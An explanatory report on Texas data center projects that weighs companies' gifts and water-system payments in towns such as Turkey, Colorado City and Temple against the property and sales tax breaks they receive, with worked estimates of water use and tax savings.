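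Hospital officials in the region have shown more interest in regular revenue than in gifts. In July 2026 the trustees of the Shackelford County Hospital District, southeast of Stamford, approved commitments connected with a grant for ambulance staff. At the same meeting they discussed "Project North", a large data center that a developer wants to build about 16 miles west of Albany. Lucas reports in *Hospital Board Eyes Data Center Deal* that the developer was interested in negotiating a payment in lieu of taxes, which replaces some of the tax a local government has waived. The talks were at an early stage. The terms of such a deal may matter more to the hospital than any gift, because a yearly payment could support a payroll and a single donation cannot.

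Mike Huff, the head of Olney Hamilton Hospital, made a similar case to the Graham City Council. He told a crowd of mostly opponents that a proposed data center would bring tax revenue to the county's strained hospital system, according to the Olney Enterprise's *OHH Endorses Data Center*. Huff did not ask for a donation. His hospital was constructing a new building and would need money to run it.

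### The oil and gas precedent

Oil and gas companies made similar gifts in West Texas, some of them large, before data center companies did. San Angelo LIVE! describes the oil and gas industry's gifts as a way for the companies to weave themselves into communities, a description that also fits Google's rodeo sponsorship. The Permian Strategic Partnership, a coalition of energy companies formed in 2018, began with a pledge of more than $100 million for needs such as schools, health care and roads in the oil-producing region around Midland.

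Oil companies, however, have employed West Texans for generations and pay royalties to people who own the rights to the oil, so many residents had a financial stake in the industry before it donated to local services. A finished data center employs few people and pays no royalties to its neighbors. Apart from tax revenue, gifts may be the only benefit that most of those neighbors notice.

Google is also committing money faster than it used to. It says that it and its employees have given more than $90 million to organizations in Texas since 2005, an average of about $4.5 million a year. The Energy Impact Fund and the water fund, announced within seven months of each other, total $40 million, or roughly nine years of giving at that rate. The comparison is imperfect because the older figure includes employees' own donations, and Google may count the new funds separately from its philanthropy.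 The increase coincided with a huge expansion in the state and growing resistance to it.

Giving can continue after a data center is running. Google has operated one in Mayes County, Oklahoma, for more than a decade, and in July 2026 it announced another $500,000 for schools and nonprofits there. Oklahoma Business Voice's *Google announces $500,000 for Mayes County nonprofits and schools* (2026) lists the county historical society and a Boys & Girls Club among the recipients. However, Google has also been expanding in Oklahoma, so it still has reasons to want local support. Haskell County will be a better test of whether giving continues after construction if, in the 2030s, Google has finished building there and the hospital is still asking for help.

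## Payments for town water systems

Among gifts and pledges with known amounts, data center companies have promised far more for water than for anything else. Water is also one of residents' main objections to data centers. A payment for a town's water system can be a gift, compensation for harm, or the company's cost of getting water to its site. To tell which it is, one needs to know roughly how a small water system works and how much water a data center uses.

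### What a water tower does and what it costs

A water tower stores water high enough for gravity to push it through a town's pipes. Each 2.31 feet of height adds one pound per square inch (psi) of pressure, so water standing 100 feet above a kitchen tap arrives at about 43 psi, minus friction losses. Texas requires public water systems to maintain at least 35 psi in normal use and 20 psi during emergencies such as fires. If the pressure falls too far, contaminated water can seep into leaky pipes, and the town has to tell residents to boil their drinking water.

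The tank also lets a small town's well pump run steadily, since the tank fills overnight and drains when demand peaks in the morning. Storage matters even more in a fire. A crew using 500 gallons a minute for two hours needs 60,000 gallons, but a pump that produces 100 gallons a minute would supply only 12,000 in that time. The other 48,000 gallons have to be in the tank before the fire starts. A tower also keeps supplying water during a power failure until it runs empty.

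Small steel water towers generally cost from about one million to a few million dollars, depending on their capacity, height and foundations. The $3 million that QTS has promised for Turkey's tower is within that range and may also cover new pipes or the removal of the old tower.

Turkey had 317 residents at the 2020 census, so the tower costs almost $9,500 per resident. If the town borrowed $3 million over 30 years at 4% interest, it would owe about $173,000 a year. Divided among 200 customers, that would add $72 to every monthly water bill. A city with 30,000 customers could repay the same loan for less than 50 cents a month per customer. Turkey also lost 104 residents between 2010 and 2020, and a lender has to consider how many people will be left to pay the bills in 25 years.

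State and federal agencies offer cheap loans and some grants to towns in this position, but the towns have to compete for them and usually need engineering plans before they can get construction money. A company can pay for the tower directly, which makes its offer hard to refuse.

### Turkey and the QTS campus

Lancium brought the data center to Turkey. The Texas company prepares large sites with their own electrical infrastructure and leases them to data center operators. In June 2025, dozens of people at a town hall in Turkey questioned Lancium's chief executive, Michael McNamara, and others for three and a half hours. Four days later, the Hall County commissioners approved a 75% property tax abatement for the project, the Caprock Courier (2025) reported. Lancium had asked for 85%.

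QTS, which the investment firm Blackstone owns, publicly joined the project on July 13, 2026. In a joint news release, QTS and Lancium said they expected the campus to bring more than $10 billion in investment. QTS plans up to 11 buildings on 465 acres about four miles south of town, according to *QTS*, a page in Baxtel's trade directory of data centers. The campus will start with a one-gigawatt connection to the grid. The first phase should open in 2028, and expansions could continue through 2035. Grading of the site began in May 2026.

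QTS expects the campus to create 350 permanent jobs, which is more than the number of people who live in the town of Turkey. Construction could employ up to 7,000 workers at its peak, about two and a half times the population of Hall County.

On August 31, QTS (2026) pledged $250 million over ten years for water infrastructure and conservation in Texas, beginning with Turkey's tower. The only other project with a stated amount was a $15 million partnership with the Bonneville Environmental Foundation, a national nonprofit that restores watersheds. The partnership will fund work such as finding leaks, restoring habitat and making irrigation more efficient. Together, the tower and the partnership make up about 7% of the pledge, leaving $232 million without a named project. Some of that could go to Howard County, where QTS plans another $10 billion campus, according to its *Data Center development*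 page. Nine days after the Texas announcement, QTS launched a $1 billion global water pledge. It is unclear whether this includes the Texas money.

On October 9, QTS and Lancium announced a broader agreement to support water infrastructure and other priorities in the town of Turkey. Baxtel puts the companies' funding at up to $15.5 million, or almost $49,000 per resident. Even that maximum is less than 0.2% of the planned investment in the campus, and it may include the $3 million for the tower. The Tribune published its $343 million count eight days before the agreement, so the count cannot include this funding, apart from any money QTS had already promised.

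QTS announced the tower more than a year after the county granted the project's tax abatement, when grading was well under way, so the tower did not help win the abatement unless the companies had promised it privately. QTS had other reasons to want goodwill. In January 2026 it had dropped plans for a campus near Madison, Wisconsin, after the village of DeForest said it intended to deny an annexation request. In July it gave up on the enormous Digital Gateway project in Virginia, where residents and a preservation group had won a lawsuit overturning the rezoning. The local opponents in these cases had legal powers that Texas counties lack, but the setbacks showed that a hostile community could lead the company to abandon a project.

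State politicians were probably another intended audience. In June, Governor Abbott had called for an end to data centers' tax breaks and a ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods. w.media's *QTS to build up to 11 data centers on Lancium's Texas campus* (2026) observes that the companies' plans for the campus met most of Abbott's demands. The water pledge came four weeks after he paused new grid connections, and QTS's announcement included praise from the area's state senator and state representative. The old tower still needs replacing, though. State Senator Charles Perry described the town's water infrastructure as one of its "most significant needs", and nobody seems to have disputed that.

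### Whether the campus and the town share groundwater

QTS and Lancium say the campus will not use Turkey's municipal water system. They expect to use on-site wells or bring in water from elsewhere. This protects the town's pumps and pipes, but not necessarily its groundwater, because a private well and a town well can draw on the same aquifer.

QTS's project page, *Hall County, Texas*, gives unusually specific estimates of how much water the company will need. The table extends them to all 11 buildings, assuming that QTS's estimate for an average facility applies to each.

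| Use | QTS's estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Earthwork | 13 million gallons a month for about seven months | 91 million gallons |
| Underground utilities | 519,000 gallons a month for nine months | 4.7 million gallons |
| First fill of the cooling systems | 600,000 gallons per building | 6.6 million gallons |
| Operation | 50,000 gallons a month per building | 6.6 million gallons a year |

Earthwork uses by far the most water, as crews wet the soil to compact and stabilize it. At 100 gallons per person per day, Turkey's residents would take almost eight years to use 91 million gallons. QTS says it will haul in all its construction water and take none from local groundwater wells. With 5,000-gallon trucks, the earthwork alone would take about 2,600 loads a month. QTS's page refers only to "approved external sources", so residents cannot tell from it whether the water comes from a place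 with plenty to spare or from another dry part of the region.

QTS is considering on-site wells, among other options, to supply restrooms, kitchens and other everyday needs once the campus is running. The 11 buildings would use about 18,000 gallons a day, a little more than half as much as the town. A well pumping 13 gallons a minute could supply them. A farmer who puts one foot of water on a 120-acre field uses 39 million gallons, about six times the campus's annual use. If QTS's estimates are right, the campus would be a minor user of groundwater, even if it shared an aquifer with the town.

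QTS does not name the aquifer on its page. The Seymour Aquifer lies beneath parts of Hall County in separate patches, so two wells a few miles apart could draw on the same patch or on different ones. QTS could easily settle the question by publishing the location and depth of its planned wells and testing whether pumping them lowers the water in the town's wells. This would be worth doing because groundwater in the Panhandle is already declining, according to a Texas Tribune (2025) article that listed Turkey among four data center sites planned there. Robert Mace, a water expert who directs the Meadows Center, told the Tribune that he did not know where enormous new data centers would find water in a state already short of it. His concern applies much more to evaporative cooling than to the system QTS describes.

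The campus does not use town water, but construction workers who rent rooms or park trailers in Turkey will. A few hundred of them would double demand on a system built for a few hundred people. In that case, the tower would partly meet demand that the project created.

### Colorado City's infrastructure fund

In July 2026, thunderstorms knocked out the power and the backup generators at a pump station for the wells of Colorado City, a West Texas town of about 4,000 people. Water pressure collapsed and taps ran dry. The town already had aging pipes and pumps and a history of outages, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Data Center, AI Companies Pay to Upgrade Colorado City's Water System* (2026).

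In September, Cipher Digital, Fluidstack and Anthropic set up a nonprofit, the Colorado City Infrastructure Fund, to help repair the town's water system. All three are involved in Barber Lake, a 300-megawatt data center just outside the city limits. Cipher Digital, a former bitcoin mining specialist, owns the site. Fluidstack, which provides computing to AI companies, leases it, and Google guarantees the lease. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, uses the computers. The companies scheduled the fund's launch for September 14, around the time Barber Lake was due to start delivering computing capacity.

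Kate Franko, Fluidstack's head of public affairs, was one of the scheduled speakers. She is apparently the same Kate Franko who spoke for Google when it gave grants to charities in Ellis County.

The fund is a 501(c)(3), a charity that can accept tax-deductible donations. A separate charity has some advantages over a payment to the city. Several companies can contribute, other donors can join later, and a future council cannot redirect the money. But residents don't elect the charity's board, and Texas's open-meetings and public-records laws generally don't cover a private charity that receives no public money. It must file an annual federal tax return that anyone can read, but the return appears long after the money is spent, and the public version need not name the donors.

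It is unclear how much the companies have contributed, who will control the board, and which repairs will come first. More reliable backup power at the pump station would address the immediate cause of the July failure, and more elevated storage would supply the town for longer when the pumps stop. Replacing old pipes would reduce leaks but would not have kept the pumps running in July.

The companies can certainly afford a substantial fund. Cipher expected $3 billion from the first ten years of Fluidstack's lease when it announced the deal, as Weiss (2025), in *Google backs $3 billion deal with Bitcoin miner*, reported. In October 2026 it extended the lease to 20 years, which raised the site's contracted revenue to more than $9 billion, according to Baxtel's *Cipher Digital*. A tenth of 1% of that would be $9 million, more than $2,000 for each resident. (Revenue is not profit, and Cipher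 has to pay for the site out of it.)

Cipher says that Barber Lake uses only non-potable water from its own site, and Mayor Ruben Hurt has confirmed that it is not a city water customer. If this is true, the town's pipes would have needed the same repairs without the data center, and the fund is close to being a gift. The companies created the fund when the campus was nearly ready to operate and they no longer needed permission to build, which is also consistent with a gift.

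### What closed-loop cooling saves and what it costs

The companies' assurances to both towns depend on their cooling systems. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. Evaporation does this cheaply, with each gallon carrying away about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, but the evaporated water can't be reused. In a closed loop, water picks up heat from the computers, passes through outdoor equipment where fans blow air over the pipes, and returns to the building. On hot days, the system usually also needs refrigeration because outdoor air alone cannot cool the water enough.

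QTS says its design can save about 300 million gallons of water a year compared with traditional cooling, which is plausible for a single building. If 11 buildings shared a gigawatt of electricity equally, each would use about 91 megawatts, and removing that much heat by evaporation all year would take a little over 300 million gallons. The whole campus would save more than 3 billion gallons a year, compared with its expected use of 6.6 million gallons.

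QTS also claims that a facility will use less water over its lifetime than a typical golf course uses in a year. This may be true of a single building, but an 11-building campus would use about 139 million gallons over 20 years, including the first fill, which is more than most golf courses use in a year. The comparison also appears to leave out construction, which would add nearly 100 million gallons.

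Estimates of the first fill vary. QTS expects to need 600,000 gallons per building, while Google expects 1.5 to 2 million. US 105's *Temple Reaches Water Agreement with Rowan Data Center* reports that Rowan expects a fill of 1 to 2 million gallons in Temple, where the city caps the company's daily use at 4,000 gallons. The differences could reflect the size of the buildings or the design of the pipes. In each case, if the system doesn't leak and operators rarely have to drain it, the fill is a one-time demand that a town could schedule for a wet month.

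Closed-loop cooling uses extra electricity for fans and refrigeration, in an amount that depends on the climate and the design. If it added 5% to the demand of a one-gigawatt campus, the campus would need another 50 megawatts. A typical efficient gas-fired power plant with cooling towers evaporates about 200 gallons of water for each megawatt-hour it generates, so supplying the extra power all year would use about 88 million gallons. That is 13 times as much as the campus itself would use, but only about 3% of the 3 billion gallons that evaporative cooling would need, and the water would come from wherever the plant was. Wind and solar power would need almost none. Closed-loop cooling is therefore a very good choice for a dry town, though it adds to the demand on a grid that residents also worry about.

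Stamford Mayor James Decker said the town would never have talked to Google if the company had proposed evaporative cooling (Dennehy, 2026, *'You'd have to be nervous'*). Google is using air cooling at its Haskell County sites. That condition probably protected Stamford's water more than any gift could, because it avoided the demand that a gift would have had to offset.

### How a 250% offset works

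Some payments fund projects that save or restore water elsewhere rather than a town's pipes. Companies call this replenishment. They estimate how much water the projects save or restore and count it against what their data centers use.

Rowan Digital Infrastructure's data center in Medina County, west of San Antonio, has one of the most ambitious water offset targets. Rowan announced in *Local Investment Drives 250% Water Offset at Cinco* (2026) that it and the technology company that will use the site would offset 250% of the project's water use. Their money goes to the Edwards Aquifer Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports the public authority regulating the southern part of the aquifer. The authority will use it to help farmers replace flood irrigation with more efficient equipment, such as center pivots, which are long sprinkler arms that rotate around a field.

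An offset percentage is the water saved as a percentage of the water used. Rowan did not announce a dollar amount or a volume of water, but its limits in Temple allow a rough illustration. A data center that needed a 2-million-gallon fill and then used 4,000 gallons a day would use 16.6 million gallons in ten years. A 250% offset would require farmers to save 41.5 million gallons over the same period, or about 4.2 million gallons a year. After replacing the water the data center used, this would leave a net gain of 24.9 million gallons.

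Rowan's 250% offset target is high mainly because the data center uses so little water. That low use is to Rowan's credit, but it makes the percentage a poor measure of how much Rowan is doing for the aquifer, and a volume in gallons would be more informative. If a better irrigation system saves nine inches of water a year, installing it on 17 acres would meet the target, and one center pivot covering 120 acres would produce an offset of nearly 1,800%. If the data center instead used evaporative cooling that took 300 million gallons a year, the same target would require new equipment on about 3,000 acres.

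The result also depends on whether water used in construction counts. If it does, and construction took 91 million gallons, as QTS expects for earthwork at Turkey, the same savings would offset 39% of the total. Rowan says the target covers the water used "in connection with" the project, which may or may not include construction.

Saving water helps the place where a company uses water only if the saved water comes from the same source. Rowan meets this condition because Cinco will draw on the Edwards Aquifer and the farmers will save water from the same aquifer, according to *Water sustainability strategies for community driven water positive impact*, a case study by Quinbrook, an investor in Rowan. Quinbrook expects the new irrigation equipment to be in place by the end of 2026 and the savings to begin in 2027, the same year the first phase of Cinco should open. A real saving would benefit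 many people, since the aquifer supplies drinking water to more than 2.5 million.

The upgrades may save less water than they appear to. Some of the water that flood irrigation seems to waste soaks back into the ground, so reducing that waste does not save the full amount. Farmers with better equipment may also irrigate more land or plant thirstier crops. The law governing the Edwards Aquifer permits the authority to let people who install conservation equipment sell the water they save, and someone else could then pump it. The authority was also already helping farmers with these upgrades each year, so some of the upgrades might have happened without Rowan. Requiring the saved water to stay in the aquifer would solve much of this problem.

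Farmers also have reason to be wary, because data centers compete with agriculture for water, land and electricity (Lozano Carver, 2026, *Data center boom threatens Texas agriculture industry*). Paying for irrigation equipment lets a farm grow the same crop with less water, which is better for local agriculture than buying the farm for its water.

Google's $10 million Texas Water Impact Fund is less closely tied to particular sites. It could pay for about three towers like Turkey's, but Lozano Carver describes it as money to restore resources, which usually means conservation projects rather than town infrastructure. Google also aims to replenish 120% of the fresh water it consumes by 2030, on average across its offices and data centers. Because the goal is an average, a large saving in one river basin can make up for a shortfall in another, so a restored wetland near Houston could count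 toward the goal without benefiting a town in West Texas.

The same problem could affect the $15 million that QTS is spending through the Bonneville Environmental Foundation. Repairing leaks in a town's pipes would help that town immediately, while habitat restoration might greatly benefit wildlife without improving anyone's water supply.

### Gifts, repairs and the cost of service

Water payments can be classified by whether the town would have needed the same work without the data center. Turkey's tower was already aging and Colorado City's pumps were failing, so payments for them are mostly gifts. A payment that makes up for water the project takes, or for damage it does, is compensation. If the work is needed to supply the data center, the payment is a business expense, like a homebuilder's payment to connect a new subdivision.

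Many projects serve both the company and the town. Suppose a company pays $10 million for a water main and uses 80% of its capacity. It has spent roughly $8 million on its own supply and given the town something worth up to $2 million, although the announcement will probably credit it with all $10 million. Temple's $38.5 million infrastructure deal with Rowan may be a similar mixture. The city council approved the deal together with a tax break (Williams, 2026, *Temple council approves Rowan data center tax break, $38M investment deal*), and Rowan is also a customer of the city's water system.

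A developer can list its community spending separately from the water and sewer work its own campus needs. For Project Jupiter, a data center campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, STACK Infrastructure and its partner announced $56.9 million in water and community commitments. STACK also promised to pay in full for any water and sewer improvements the campus needed. Texas towns could ask developers for the same separation to see how much of an offer is for residents.

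Stamford's negotiations with Google are harder to classify. The town is considering enlarging Lake Stamford or finding secondary supplies, and Decker said the town had told Google it wanted help. The lake has more capacity than Stamford has ever used, and the town is paying for a sediment survey to find out how much water the lake holds. Google's help would be compensation if growth around the data centers uses up the spare capacity, but closer to a gift if Stamford wants the larger lake mainly to attract other businesses.

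Compensation can also lead to a dispute over whether there was any harm. Residents of one subdivision in Fayette County, Georgia, complained in 2025 of falling water pressure. According to Fortune (2026), the county utility investigated and found two large connections supplying a 615-acre QTS campus, one of which the county had not known about, and the water involved came to 29 million gallons. The county later disputed much of this story. Officials wrote in the county's *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026) that their original letter to QTS was unclear and dealt with construction, billing and the higher rate for construction water. QTS said it had paid all the charges once it learned of the billing problem, The Blackshear Times reported. County officials also said that the residents who complained relied on private wells, while QTS did not use groundwater.

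According to the county, QTS did not cause the low pressure. But the case shows how a utility can lose track of a very large customer during construction, when a closed-loop campus uses water fastest. QTS expects the earthwork at Turkey to take about three times as much water as the amount at issue in Georgia. It has promised to truck that water in, which would avoid straining Turkey's system as long as someone checks that the water comes from elsewhere.

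### The missing water-use figures

Nobody can reliably tell whether a company's payment for a town water system is compensation or a gift without knowing how much water its data center uses. The Texas Water Development Board's annual survey should provide that information, but most data centers do not respond to it.

Because data is lacking, estimates of the industry's water use can differ widely. Data centers in Texas used 25 billion gallons of water in 2025 and could use 161 billion by 2030, The Austin Chronicle reported. If all of that growth came from the 248 data centers that the Tribune counted as planned in June, each would use almost 550 million gallons a year, more than 80 times what QTS expects its entire Turkey campus to use. The projection may assume that many new sites will cool by evaporation, or it may include water used at power plants. Companies' estimates may also be too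 low. Metered figures would resolve most of this uncertainty, at least for sites already running.

Governor Abbott has ordered the water board to penalize data centers that don't report, but existing penalties are light and may give the state little leverage, according to The Texas Tribune. Failing to complete the survey is a Class C misdemeanor, which in Texas carries a fine of no more than $500. That wouldn't deter a company with a $10 billion campus, and a company that wanted to keep its water use private might choose to pay the fine.

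Towns can get better information about a data center's water use when they supply the water. Temple can enforce its limit of 4,000 gallons a day because Rowan's water passes through a city meter. Turkey won't have that advantage if QTS drills its own wells, and Colorado City doesn't have it with Barber Lake. When a data center promises not to use a town's water, the town has no meter of its own to read. Turkey could ask QTS to meter its wells and publish the readings every month, which would cost the company almost nothing compared with a $3 million tower.

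## What companies save in taxes compared with what they give

Data centers in Texas can get two main tax breaks. The state exempts qualifying projects from its sales tax, and cities and counties can waive part of their property tax for up to ten years. For a large campus, either break can be worth more than everything the company gives to nearby towns. A town may still gain overall, because the state bears the cost of the sales tax exemption and the town would collect nothing from a campus built somewhere else.

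### The state sales tax exemption

Texas businesses normally pay 6.25% state sales tax on equipment and electricity. Under an exemption the legislature created in 2013, a qualifying data center pays none on its servers, cooling systems, electricity and certain other purchases. It still owes local sales tax of up to 2%.

To qualify for the tax exemption, a data center needs at least 100,000 square feet of space. Its companies must invest $200 million within five years and create 20 jobs that pay at least 120% of the county's average wage. The state comptroller, who collects Texas's taxes, certifies each project. The exemption lasts 10 years, or 15 if the investment reaches $250 million, and the largest projects can get 20 years. These investment thresholds are low by current standards, since many new campuses cost billions of dollars.

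A company saves $62.5 million in state tax on each $1 billion of exempt equipment it buys, and it saves more every year on electricity. A campus that constantly drew one gigawatt at $50 per megawatt-hour would spend $438 million a year on power and save about $27 million in tax. If half of the $10 billion investment in QTS's campus near Turkey goes to exempt purchases, the state will forgo more than $310 million, about 20 times the $15.5 million that QTS and Lancium may give the town.

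The comptroller's office estimates that the exemption will cost $1.3 billion statewide in 2026 and $3.2 billion over the next two years, the Tribune reported in April. The Tribune's October article gave the two-year cost as "at least $3 billion". At a 6.25% rate, $1.3 billion would mean about $21 billion of tax-free purchases in one year. Estimates of this kind usually assume that companies would buy the same things in Texas without the exemption, but some would not, so repealing it would raise less than the estimates suggest.

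### How a property tax abatement works

Several local governments tax the same piece of land, each at its own rate. They include the county, the school district, the city if the land is inside one, and often a hospital or college district. Chapter 312 of the Tax Code, the Texas Legislature's *Property Redevelopment and Tax Abatement Act*, lets all of them except school districts waive part of their tax. For a city, the process has six steps, and counties follow broadly similar rules:

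1. The council adopts guidelines for abatements after a public hearing. The guidelines last two years, and changing them sooner takes a three-fourths vote.
2. The company applies. Information about its equipment and business activities stays confidential until the two sides sign an agreement.
3. The council holds another hearing and designates the site a "reinvestment zone". The term suggests a run-down neighborhood, but farmland can qualify if the designation is likely to attract major investment.
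4. The city gives 30 days' notice of the meeting where the council will vote on the agreement. The notice has to name the property owner and estimate the cost of the project.
5. A majority of the council approves the agreement at a regular meeting. It can exempt part of the property's value for no more than ten years.
6. The owner certifies every year that it is complying. If it fails to build what it promised, the city can recover the lost tax.

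The abatement applies only to value added after the agreement. If a company buys farmland worth $1 million and builds a $1 billion data center in a county that charges $0.40 per $100 of value, it would normally owe the county about $4 million a year. With a 75% abatement, the county would waive $3 million of that, and the company would pay $1 million on the data center and $4,000 on the original value of the land.

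Servers lose value quickly, so a county that waives tax for the first ten years may be waiving it when the property is worth the most. The county will still have valuable property to tax in year eleven if the tenant keeps replacing its servers, but if the tenant leaves, the county may never collect much of the revenue it expected. Local appraisers must report a property's value to the comptroller for three years after an abatement ends, so the state will eventually have good evidence on how often this happens.

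### Why schools keep little of the gain

School taxes are usually the largest part of a Texas property tax bill. School districts cannot grant abatements under Chapter 312, so a data center with a generous county abatement can still owe substantial school taxes. However, most of that money does not increase local school budgets, because the state reduces its aid in response.

The state sets a basic level of funding for each school district, based largely on how many students attend and what they need. The district taxes local property at a set rate, and the state makes up any shortfall. If the district raises more than its basic amount, it has to give up the excess, a process called recapture.

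For example, a small district with $400 million of taxable property and a basic entitlement of $6 million a year would raise $2.4 million at $0.60 per $100, and the state would add $3.6 million. A new $1 billion data center would bring in another $6 million. The state would then stop paying its $3.6 million and recapture the $2.4 million above the entitlement. The district would still have $6 million, and the state would gain $6 million.

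Districts do keep most of the separate tax that pays off their construction debt. At $0.20 per $100, the same data center would contribute $2 million a year, enough to help build a new school or lower the rate for other taxpayers. Districts also keep some of the optional tax they can charge above the basic rate. Still, a district next to a multibillion-dollar campus can struggle to pay its teachers. This may be one reason schools welcome science equipment from a company that already pays them millions in tax.

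Counties, cities, hospital districts and college districts have no comparable system, so they keep what they collect. Sites on unincorporated land are not subject to city property tax, and for them the county's decision on an abatement matters most.

### Temple's deal for the last Rowan building

Rowan Digital Infrastructure plans six data centers in Temple, the last of which is the Lasso building, according to Williams (2026) in *Rowan Digital Infrastructure pursues final planned data center in Temple*. Connect CRE's *Temple Okays Just Under $16M in Incentives for Data Center Builder* reports that an earlier agreement with the city gave Rowan a ten-year, 50% tax abatement on the added value of its site, worth an estimated $15.8 million. The agreement required Rowan to invest at least $700 million and create 40 full-time jobs with an average salary of $80,000. The abatement works out to about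 $395,000 per required job.

Residents fought the expansion for months. At one crowded meeting, the council annexed more than 185 acres and rezoned about 300 acres of agricultural land, while Mayor Tim Davis postponed a vote on tax incentives, local television station KXXV reported. After eight hours at another meeting, the council approved a development agreement, and opponents then threatened a recall, according to KXXV's *Residents threaten city council recall after local leaders approve Rowan data center*. Sarah and Joe Royer, who lead the opposition, said they would petition to remove Davis and two council members, US 105 reported.

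During the September debate over Lasso, Sarah Royer, who founded Temple Stands Together, told the council that it had given Rowan a 50% abatement and Meta a 75% abatement while residents were making payments on $118 million of debt for the companies' infrastructure. Davis replied that people who had complained about high taxes and city debt were now complaining about a chance to "knock a home run" for the tax base. Both remarks appear in KXXV's *Temple council talks data center tax breaks and regulations* (2026). The city was also considering a 200-foot buffer between data centers and homes, which one resident pointed out was shorter than a football field. Williams reported that after a second hearing on September 17, the council approved a tax break for Lasso and a $38.5 million infrastructure deal.

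In an open letter that the City of Temple published, Davis projects that each Rowan project will bring the city about $7 million during its ten-year abatement and about $12 million a year afterward. The $7 million is probably a yearly figure, though the letter's wording is ambiguous. Davis calls it "annual revenue" and says it would run four of the city's eight fire stations. A ten-year total of $7 million would also make little sense with a 50% abatement, because revenue would have to rise 17-fold when the abatement ended.

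If the figure is yearly, the city collects $70 million over the decade and gives up about $50 million, or $5 million a year. That $50 million is more than three times the $15.8 million estimate for the earlier agreement. The lower estimate may be based on Rowan investing only the required minimum, or it may exclude the servers a tenant would install, which can cost more than the building. Assuming Lasso's terms are similar, a reasonable range for the tax waived is $16 million to $50 million. This range covers only the city's tax, since Bell County and other local bodies make their own decisions.

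Davis's figures also help answer Royer's complaint about debt. Repaying $118 million over 20 years at 4% interest would cost about $8.7 million a year. If the projections are right, two Rowan projects paying $7 million each would more than cover those payments, even during their abatements.

Joe Royer, an opponent of the project, gave the council a breakdown of the announced $38.5 million, according to the automatic captions of Red Tape Recordings' *City of Temple* (2026). He said that $10 million was for an aquifer storage project, $3 million depended on voters approving a bond, and the other $25 million was money Rowan already had to pay under existing contracts. His amounts add up to the announced total, allowing for rounding.

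Aquifer storage means putting water underground when there is plenty and pumping it out during a drought. City Manager Brynn Myers has said that the project will benefit residents and that the data center will not use it, according to KXXV's *Temple's data center, water and budget*. In July the city, Rowan and regulators rejected activists' claims that the storage well was tied to Rowan, according to KDH News' *Temple officials, Rowan, regulators reject aquifer allegations from activist group* (2026). Sarah Royer told the council in September that she had found a contract promising Rowan additional water if it built a well for the city. She said the city had not answered her request for records that might show the contract had ended. If Myers is right, the $10 million mostly benefits the public, but some of the benefit goes to Rowan if the contract is still in force and covers this well.

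The $25 million is harder to defend as a gift. A payment that Rowan already owed is not a new benefit, and much of the money probably pays for infrastructure that Rowan's own buildings need. According to Davis's letter, developers must fund and build the road improvements the city requires for their projects, and they cannot open a building until they have finished the work or guaranteed the money. The table compares three ways of counting Rowan's payment with the low and high estimates of the tax the city waives.

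| Rowan's money that counts | Share of a $15.8 million tax break | Share of a $50 million tax break |
|---|---|---|
| All $38.5 million | 244% | 77% |
| $13 million, without the money Royer says Rowan already owed | 82% | 26% |
| $10 million, also without the money that depends on a bond | 63% | 20% |

The higher estimate of the tax break is more convincing because it comes from the city's own revenue projections, and Royer's breakdown is plausible. Together they suggest that Rowan is returning between a fifth and a quarter of what it saves in city property tax. If the $25 million turns out to be new money for residents, Rowan is returning most of those savings.

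A good objection to this calculation is that Rowan could have kept its land out of the city. Since 2019, Texas cities have generally needed a landowner's consent to annex land, and Temple cannot collect property tax outside its limits. Without annexation, Temple would have had no tax to waive and would have received nothing. Compared with that outcome, the city gained $7 million a year by offering the abatement. Annexation also let it apply its own rules on noise and traffic, which Davis describes as one of the main benefits.

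But Rowan had strong reasons to stay. It needed city water and was developing five other data centers nearby. A threat to move the last of six buildings to another state is much weaker than a threat to move the first. Temple might have gotten the same building with a smaller tax break, though nobody outside the negotiations can know how much smaller.

### Medina County and other local deals

Medina County gave Rowan's 440-acre Cinco project, near the city of Lytle, a larger percentage tax break than Rowan received in Temple. Riecher reports in *$2.1 Billion "hyperscaler"* that county commissioners unanimously approved an 80% abatement for the first ten years of the $2.1 billion campus, and values the break at $17 million. Rowan was to maintain 40 full-time jobs there at 120% of the county's average wage.

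If $17 million is 80% of the tax, the full amount would be about $21 million over ten years, and the county would keep a little over $4 million, or $425,000 a year. The $17 million estimate looks low because it implies an annual county tax of only $0.10 per $100 of a $2.1 billion investment, and Texas counties typically charge several times that. At $0.40, an 80% abatement on the full investment would waive $67 million over ten years and leave the county $17 million. The amount waived is probably between $17 million and $67 million, because the campus will take time to build and its equipment will lose value.

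The known gifts in the county are small compared with the tax savings. The $10,000 barbecue for first responders, whoever paid for it, cost less than a thousandth of the lower estimate of those savings. Rowan's irrigation payment could be worth much more than the barbecue, but its amount is unknown.

Riecher reports in *Lytle council approves Project Cinco 80% tax incentive* that the city of Lytle has approved its own 80% abatement for Cinco. The site is outside the city limits, so this abatement will have no effect unless Lytle annexes the land. Rowan said it would request annexation when the first phase was finished and would follow Lytle's ordinances in any case. As in Temple, the city is waiving part of a tax it could not otherwise collect.

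In Haskell County, the tax break and the community payments are in the same agreement. Civic IQ's *Haskell County Approves Tax Abatement Deal for $1B Data Center Project* (2026), a brief summary from a company that tracks local government records, describes an April 2026 deal with Ascendant Site Solutions. For the roughly $1 billion first phase, Ascendant will make a yearly payment in lieu of taxes of $425,000 or 25% of the county tax, whichever is greater. It will also pay $200,000 a year for "community investment", $400,000 a year for public services and a one-time $1.5 million for emergency support.

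Over ten years, these payments would total at least $11.75 million. If the county's tax rate were $0.40 and the property kept its value, the full tax on the first phase would be $40 million and the payments would total $17.5 million, about 44% of that tax. The county could have collected more by charging the full tax, if the project had still gone ahead. The "community investment" payment is therefore part of what the company pays for the abatement.

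Published values for abatements can also be badly wrong. The Real Deal's *Cloudburst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center* (2026) reports that Guadalupe County approved an estimated $500 million abatement for a $14.5 billion project. The San Marcos Daily Record gives $500 million as the project's minimum value. A $500 million abatement over ten years would average $50 million a year, or 0.34% of the $14.5 billion. To reach that amount, the county would have to waive nearly all its tax on the project, and the property would have to keep its full value. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the project's minimum value was mistaken for the value of the abatement. On a $500 million project, an abatement at the same 0.34% rate would total $17 million over ten years.

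### Comparing the statewide totals

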